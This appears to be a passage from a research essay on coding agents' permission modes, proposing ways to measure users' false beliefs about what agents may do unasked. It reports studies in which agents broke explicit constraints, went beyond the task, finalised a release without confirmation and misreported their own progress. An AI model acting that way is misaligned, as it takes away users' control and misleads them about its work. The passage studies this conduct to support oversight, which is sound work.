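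Tang and colleagues examined what users objected to. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and pick out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The model then checked its findings and discarded those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 percent genuine. The table shows how often each type of problem occurred. The columns add up to more than 100 percent because an episode could involve several types.

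| What the agent did | All episodes | In code editors | In terminals |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own progress | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the task | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
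| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Breaches of constraints make up half of the episodes in terminals, but they were more frequent in editors. Developers working in editors had 13.2 episodes of any type per 100 messages, compared with 5.1 in terminals. Combining these rates with the shares in the table gives roughly 4 breaches per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 in terminals. Breaches also became a larger share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes of all types became less frequent.

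A developer whose agent breaks a constraint may have understood the agent's permissions correctly. Some of the constraints were about approval, as when agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop. These developers could have been confused about the mode, because the software rather than the model often produces the approval prompts, and a message to the model will not turn them off. But if the model was asking its own questions, the developers were right to expect it to stop.

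When agents went beyond the task, they often treated a question as permission to edit. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The developer replied only about the format, so we can't tell whether they had expected the agent to ask before editing.

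Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation. The categories do not distinguish limits the user typed from limits the software was supposed to enforce.

The researchers also labelled the causes of each episode, and attributed 74 percent of the broken constraints to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction. Their other categories include vague instructions and lost context, but none covers a user's false belief about what the software would prevent. Even if a developer had written "I thought plan mode blocked edits", the researchers would have had to label the episode with a different cause.

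Tang and colleagues warn that their method finds only problems that the developer corrected in writing, so it misses bad edits that the developer undid without comment or never noticed. They expect it to cover broken constraints and overreach better than small coding errors, which people are less likely to complain about.

The findings that the model discarded suggest that developers may often stay silent about how an agent behaves. About 2,000 of these findings described an action the developer had not requested but did not visibly object to. In nearly 600 more, the model had criticised how the agent worked, such as its not asking first, although the developer had expressed no such preference. These developers may have been satisfied, may not have noticed, or may have assumed that the agent would ask about anything important.

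Nanda and colleagues defined types of misbehaviour from sessions that Meta's engineers had marked with a "dislike", then used a language model to search for them in about 43,000 records of agent runs from a five-week period. The search found that the agent had not followed instructions in 16 percent of the runs and had made unrequested changes in 6.6 percent. This method can find problems that the user never mentioned, but it compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions, so it cannot show whether the user knew that the agent was able to make such changes without asking.

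### What the records can bound

Settings data can put an upper limit on how many people could make a particular mistake. For example, only users with a broad allow rule can be wrong about manual mode because they forgot that rule. In June 2026, at most 24 or 48 percent of active terminal users had such a rule, depending on how one reads Anthropic's figures. The number who had forgotten it could be far smaller.

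An analyst could count the minimum number of users who were mistaken about an agent's permissions by searching conversations for messages such as "I thought you would ask first" and checking which mode was on at the time. None of these studies did this, and the public datasets may not include the mode.

Session records cannot establish an upper limit on how common mode confusion is overall, and collecting more of them would not help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, but the researchers could not ask users whether they had got what they wanted, so they judged this from the transcripts. Each user message led to about ten agent actions on average, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The transcripts may not show whether users handed over those decisions knowingly or expected the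 agent to consult them about the important ones.

Suppose two people each run an agent in auto mode, and only one wrongly expects it to ask before deleting project files. If the agent deletes nothing, neither has a reason to complain, and their session records could be identical.

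## How to detect a mistaken belief in a session record

When session records are identical, an analyst can find out which users are mistaken only by asking them. Asking every user constantly would be impractical and would change how they work. A study could instead question a small random sample and use the answers to measure how reliably signs in the record, such as a surprised message, indicate a false belief.

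The procedure below is a proposal that combines existing methods. The analyst reconstructs what the agent was permitted to do at each point in the session, finds the stretches where the user is most likely to be wrong about it, and looks there for signs of a false belief. People and a language model then label those signs, and belief probes test the labels. The example messages are invented, and so are the numbers in the calculations unless a source is named.

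### Rebuilding the permission state

The analyst first needs to know what the agent could do without asking permission at each point in the session. Claude Code can export much of this information as events sent to an organisation's own logging system, as Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains. Elastic, which makes software for storing and searching logs, lists an event that records each change of permission mode, including the old mode, the new mode and the trigger. Another event records the decision on each action and the source of that decision, which, according to Niemi, separates automatic approvals from approvals by the user.

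For Cowork, Anthropic also records the permission mode and the classifier's verdict with each decision to allow or refuse an action. The verdict "unavailable" means the check failed and Cowork refused the action. Without the verdict, an analyst could think the user had refused it.

Researchers have to arrange this logging in advance. Claude Code's telemetry is off unless someone turns it on, and Niemi notes that it leaves out the text of prompts and the details of actions by default. With those defaults, a researcher could see that a user refused an action, but not what the action was or what the user wrote next.

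Researchers can fill some gaps in the session record with hooks, which are programs that Claude Code runs at set points in a session. Anthropic provides hooks for approval prompts, refusals in auto mode, notifications, changes to settings, and the start and end of a subagent's work. A hook can also block an action, so one used for research should only write to the log and return no decision.

The logs may still be incomplete at important moments. In *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec*, the developer belljun3395 found no permission mode in the data that hooks received when a session or subagent started, or when Claude Code condensed a conversation. The specification does not list auto mode, so it may describe an older version. A hook installed only in the personal settings file on the user's computer also stops logging when the work moves to the cloud, because cloud sessions do not read that file.

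Because the mode is only part of the permission state, the analyst also needs the software version and a copy of the settings files, saved at the start and after every change. The analyst can then choose a few test actions, such as editing a source file, running a Python command and pushing code, and work out whether each would run unchecked, go to the classifier, bring up a prompt or be refused at each moment in the session. Some answers will have to be "unknown" because, for instance, Anthropic's documentation does not make clear whether broad allow rules return during a pause in auto mode.

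The analyst can test the reconstructed permissions against the logged decisions. If the reconstruction predicts a prompt for every Python command, but the log contains one that ran without approval, either the reconstruction is wrong or the software failed to apply its rules correctly. The analyst has to find out which before concluding anything about the user. A separate column should record what the screen showed, since a wrong label can mislead even a careful user.

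### Choosing which moments to examine

Reading whole sessions would take too long, so the analyst selects short stretches, called windows, that each begin with a particular event. A window might end after the user's third message or at the next mode change, whichever comes first. Four kinds of event are especially likely to leave a user with an outdated belief.

| Event | How to find it in the record | What the user may wrongly believe |
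| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The mode changes without the user's command | A mode change whose trigger was not the user's choice | The old mode is still on |
| A new default takes effect | The user's first session under the new default, with no saved mode | Sessions still start in the old mode |
| The user returns from a background run | The first message after a long gap | The agent would have stopped to ask, or would have kept going |
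| The work passes to another device, session or agent | A new session or subagent, or a change from local to cloud | The earlier permissions and limits still apply |

The record does not show exactly when a user returned. The user may read the agent's output for ten minutes before typing, and could correct a false belief in that time.

The analyst should choose the windows before looking at how users reacted. Otherwise, the sample would contain too many windows with dramatic surprises, and confusion would look more common than it is. The analyst also needs windows in which none of these events occurred, to check whether signs of confusion are more frequent after a change. These windows can also reveal long-standing mistakes, such as a user's belief that the classifier has always checked every edit.

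If the study examines every handoff but only one in 50 ordinary windows, each sampled ordinary window has to count 50 times in an overall rate. The analyst therefore needs to record each window's chance of being sampled.

### Signs of a false belief

The clearest sign of a mistaken belief is a statement of it, but such statements can be ambiguous. Suppose an agent in auto mode edits a payment file, and the user writes, "I thought you would ask first." The user may have believed that the mode required the agent to ask. They may instead have typed "check with me before touching payments" an hour earlier and trusted the model to obey. Or they may have known that nothing required the agent to ask, and be complaining about its judgement.

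To separate these explanations, the analyst can look for an earlier instruction of that kind and for similar edits that the user watched without comment. If the user next switches to manual mode, that suggests they were thinking about the settings, while repeating the instruction suggests they were relying on the model. A message such as "I thought plan mode couldn't edit files" is stronger evidence because it names the mode.

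Users may also ask for or grant a permission that the agent already has. For example, a user might type "Please turn on editing for the test files" when accept edits is already on. This user probably thinks the agent can do less than it can, and the message reveals the mistake before it causes damage. "You can edit the tests now" is more ambiguous, because people also say this to start a task or to answer a question such as "Shall I update the tests?" The record will show whether the agent had just asked such a question. In auto mode, granting permission in words can also change what the classifier allows.

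A long silence from the user is harder to interpret, and by itself it is weak evidence of a mistaken belief. For example, an agent in manual mode might ask at 14:02 to run a command, and the user might come back at 16:40 and type, "Is it finished?" The user may have thought the agent would carry on without them, or may have gone to a meeting knowing that it might stop. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, the time they have and how tired they are.

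The messages before and after the gap are more useful. "Run everything tonight and I'll read the results in the morning" suggests that the user did not expect the agent to stop. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can send a desktop notification when it needs approval. If the log shows that it sent one while the user was typing in another session, the user may have seen it and chosen to let the agent wait.

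An interruption straight after a permitted action can mean that the user expected a prompt. For example, an agent in auto mode begins to install a package, and the user presses Escape two seconds later. If they then change the version number and let the installation run, they probably objected to the version. If they write, "Why didn't you show me that first?", they may have expected a prompt. A user who has watched five installations run without a prompt in the same session has little reason to expect one for the sixth. The analyst also needs precise times, because a user may press Escape in response to one action just as the next one begins.

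Finally, a user may switch modes after a surprise. For example, an agent in auto mode pushes a branch, and within a minute the user changes to manual. The user may have just discovered that auto mode was on, may have known and decided to supervise more closely after a bad result, or may always use manual mode for the next stage of the work. The logged trigger can rule out a change made by the software. If the user chose auto mode by hand ten minutes earlier, they probably knew it was on. Discovery is more likely if the session started in auto under a new default and the user asked, "Which mode is this?" before switching.

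One mistake often produces several signs. A user who presses Escape, complains and then switches to manual mode was probably surprised only once, so the analyst should count these signs as one episode.

### Labelling the windows

Two people should label the windows independently. They could first read only the conversation and write down what the user seems to expect the agent to do without asking. They would then see the permission state and choose a label: a stated false belief, a probable false belief, doubt about the mode, another explanation, or too little evidence to tell. Reading the conversation first makes them less likely to see confusion in a message just because they know the mode changed.

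The coding rules must also exclude similar problems. One is what Wang and colleagues call "insufficient control", in which users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain an agent. A user who knows that the agent will not ask, but cannot find a way to stop it, has this problem without being confused about the mode. Another of their types covers people who do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has.

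Baumann and colleagues offer a good example of how to train the coders. Two people refined the labelling rules on ten user messages until they agreed on every label, then separately labelled 90 more. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa to allow for chance, was 0.83 when they sorted messages into three types of pushback and "no pushback", and 0.89 when they only decided whether a message was pushback.

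Agreement figures can mislead when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each flag 50 of 1,000 windows, but only 25 windows are flagged by both. They give the same label to 950 windows, so their agreement is 95 percent, although each rejects half of the windows the other flagged. Chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Tang and colleagues reported percentage agreement instead of kappa because kappa can be low for rare labels even when coders agree on most cases. A study of mode confusion should report both, and the number of windows that both coders flagged.

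Coders will probably agree less about what a user believed than about what happened, because inferring a belief is more like judging a cause. In Tang and colleagues' study, two people agreed on what had gone wrong in 79 percent of a sample of episodes, but on the cause in only 65 percent.

A language model could apply the same rules to far more windows. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used a model for similar labelling in *SWE-WhatIf*. Their system replays recorded coding sessions with a different agent, while a language model simulates the user. In one experiment, 16 people provided their own sessions and compared the replays. To decide where each replay should begin, a model labelled the user's messages as correcting, rejecting, interrupting or redirecting the agent, or as none of these.

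The model had to label each message based on what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, not on tone alone. It also had to give a reason and cite the relevant events. Both requirements would be useful in a search for mode confusion, because a person could check each label against the record.

The labels would need to change. Kim and colleagues label ordinary requests for information "none", so "Which mode are you in?" would probably get that label, although it may be a sign of doubt. Their replays also count a result as accepted if the user did not object to it. This is practical for a simulation, but a user who does not object may still be wrong about the agent's permissions.

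The simulated user can't replace a real one in a study of beliefs, because its behaviour comes from the recorded session and can't reveal a belief that left no trace there. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 between a person and a model labelling the simulator's mistakes. That figure doesn't measure how accurate the pushback labels are.

Researchers need to test any model they use for labeling against labels that people have agreed on. The model that Baumann and colleagues used to label pushback matched the human labels on 67 of 100 messages when choosing among all four labels. A more accurate model matched 74, but they chose the cheaper one because each label required reading a long transcript. The less accurate model could be a poor choice in a search for something rare, because a few extra false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

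The second check in Tang and colleagues' study removed almost half of their model's original findings. In some false alarms, the model had blamed the agent on the basis of files or actions missing from the log. Others came from the model's assumptions about how an agent should behave. Such assumptions would be a particular risk in a study of mode confusion, because a model may label a user as surprised just because the agent deleted files without asking. Researchers could require a quotation or a logged event for each label, and use software to confirm that it appears in the record.

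### Asking a sample of users

Even perfect agreement between coders would not show that they were right about what users believed, so the study also needs belief probes. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a survey of 14 earlier reviews, describes two main ways to question people during a task. In a freeze probe, researchers stop the task at an unpredictable moment, question the person, and compare the answers with the true situation. In a real-time probe, they ask one question while the task continues and also measure how long the person takes to answer.

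*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* gives an example of freeze probes. The researchers stopped a flight simulation six times, for up to five minutes each, and asked 38 questions in all. Participants turned to one side to write their answers, so they could not read the flight displays. In a military exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, the questions popped up on staff members' computers at two set times a day. Pop-ups would also suit people working with agents, but random times would be better, because users who know when a question is coming can check the mode beforehand.

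 An agent is easier to stop safely than a car in traffic, because the software can hold it between two actions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends clear questions with answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. For an agent, the software could hide the session and ask:

1. If the agent now tries to edit a source file in this folder, what will happen? (It will run unchecked, a classifier will check it, you will see a prompt, the software will refuse it, or you are not sure.)
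2. Which permission mode is the agent in?

The first question in each probe should name a different action with a fixed outcome. Asking about the action before the mode avoids prompting users to infer the answer from the mode's name.

After a wrong answer, the researchers should tell the user what the agent can do, since leaving them mistaken could put their files at risk. As in the car studies, correcting the user means the researchers can't measure how long the belief would have lasted.

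Researchers could study ordinary work over several days with experience sampling, which *Development and feasibility of a mobile experience sampling application* describes as repeatedly asking people about their experiences in their normal surroundings. This depends less on memory than a survey at the end of the week does. However, *Restoration in Its Natural Context* warns that even frequent random questions are likely to miss rare events, and that people may dismiss questions when they are busy. Researchers should therefore ask more often in the period after a change and correct for this when estimating the overall rate. They should also record every dismissed question, because users who are too busy to answer may also be too busy to check the mode.

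The questions can change behaviour. A user who is asked to name the mode may start watching the label. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* explains that repeated questions can make people monitor themselves more, and that people may adjust in anticipation of the next one. Participants came to understand their emotions more clearly, but the increase did not depend on how often they were asked, although the researchers had expected frequent questions to have a stronger effect. Asking less often may therefore not solve the problem.

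*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* separates changes in what people do from changes in how they report it. A user who is repeatedly asked about the mode might become better at tracking it, or might just learn to click "not sure" to dismiss the question quickly. A short trial could miss either effect. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* describes a one-week study that did not detect such changes, and notes that studies lasting two to six weeks did.

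Researchers could estimate the effect of questioning users by leaving out a random group and comparing how often each group checks or changes the mode. They could also base the main result on each person's first answer and use later answers to see whether people improve. Even the first answer may be affected if users know the study is about permissions, so the invitation should describe the study more generally.

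### Correcting the rate

The answers to randomly timed probes give a direct estimate of how often users are wrong. The labels can extend that estimate to many more sessions, including those without probes. To do this, the analyst needs to use the probed windows to measure the labeller's sensitivity, which is the share of false-belief windows that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other windows that it does not flag.

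Let θ be the true share of windows with a false belief and p the share that the labeller flags. The flagged windows include both real cases and false alarms:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to labels from language models:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

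Suppose the labeller flags 5 percent of windows, with a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.98 − 1), or 7.9 percent. The table shows the corrected rate for other sensitivities and specificities, with the labeller flagging 50 of 1,000 windows in every row.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Real cases among the 50 flags | False alarms among the 50 flags |
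| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 40% | 98% | 7.9% | 32 | 18 |
| 60% | 98% | 5.2% | 31 | 19 |
| 40% | 96% | 2.8% | 11 | 39 |
| 40% | 95% | 0% | 0 | 50 |

Lowering specificity by two points changes the result more than raising sensitivity by 20 points. As with the gaze classifier for drivers, this is because false alarms can come from any of the more than 900 windows without a false belief, while sensitivity affects only the few dozen windows that contain one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in 1,000 breaks a rule and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the flags wrong.

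The study therefore needs many windows in which the user's belief was correct. If the labeller wrongly flags 4 of 200 such windows, the estimated specificity is 98 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 95 to 99 percent. With sensitivity fixed at 40 percent, the corrected rate could then be between zero and about 11 percent. If the labeller wrongly flags 40 of 2,000 windows instead, that range narrows to between 6 and 9 percent.

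Real studies often have much smaller samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and estimated its specificity from 94 pairs. The model got three wrong, and one more mistake would have lowered the specificity by about one percentage point. When the model flagged a smaller share of pairs than its false-alarm rate, the correction formula would have given a negative number, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero.

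Estimating sensitivity also requires enough cases of false belief. If 8 percent of users' beliefs are wrong, 1,000 answered probes would find about 80 false beliefs. If the labeller flagged 32 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 40 percent, with a confidence interval from 30 to 51 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

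No correction can help if the labeller flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model checking conversations with transaction agents flagged no problems in one batch, and the researchers could not recover the true rate from that result. A labeller that finds no mode confusion in an archive may be unable to detect it.

Human coders' labels cannot replace the probes in this calculation. If the analyst measures the model only against those labels, the corrected figure estimates how many windows the coders would have flagged. It leaves out users who were wrong but gave no sign of it.

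The formula also assumes that the error rates from the probed windows apply to the other windows. They may not, because a labeller will probably recognise confusion more easily in users who write long messages than in users who type "ok". Where there are enough probes, the analyst should estimate the error rates separately for different kinds of session. Windows from the same person resemble one another, so confidence intervals should treat each user, not each window, as the independent unit.

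### Rates per mode change and per session

The rate of false beliefs per session depends heavily on session length. Suppose each mode change independently has a 5 percent chance of leaving the user with a false belief. Then 5 percent of users will be wrong at some point in a session with one mode change, and about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) in a session with ten. A product used for long tasks would look eight times as confusing as one used for short tasks, even though each change was equally easy to follow.

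A rate per mode change allows a fairer comparison between designs, and researchers can break it down by whether the user, the software or an administrator made the change. But it leaves out mistakes that did not begin with a change, such as a user's long-held belief that plan mode always blocks edits. The rate per session includes those mistakes and shows how many pieces of work the problem affects.

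The analyst has to measure the labeller's errors in the same unit as the rate. *Catching One in Five* could offer only a rough correction because it measured sensitivity per pattern of failure but the flagged rate per turn. A labeller that flags 40 percent of the mistaken windows may flag a much larger share of the mistaken sessions, since a long session gives it several chances to find a sign. It also has more chances to raise a false alarm. With a specificity of 98 percent per window and independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 18 percent of ten-window sessions with no mistaken belief.
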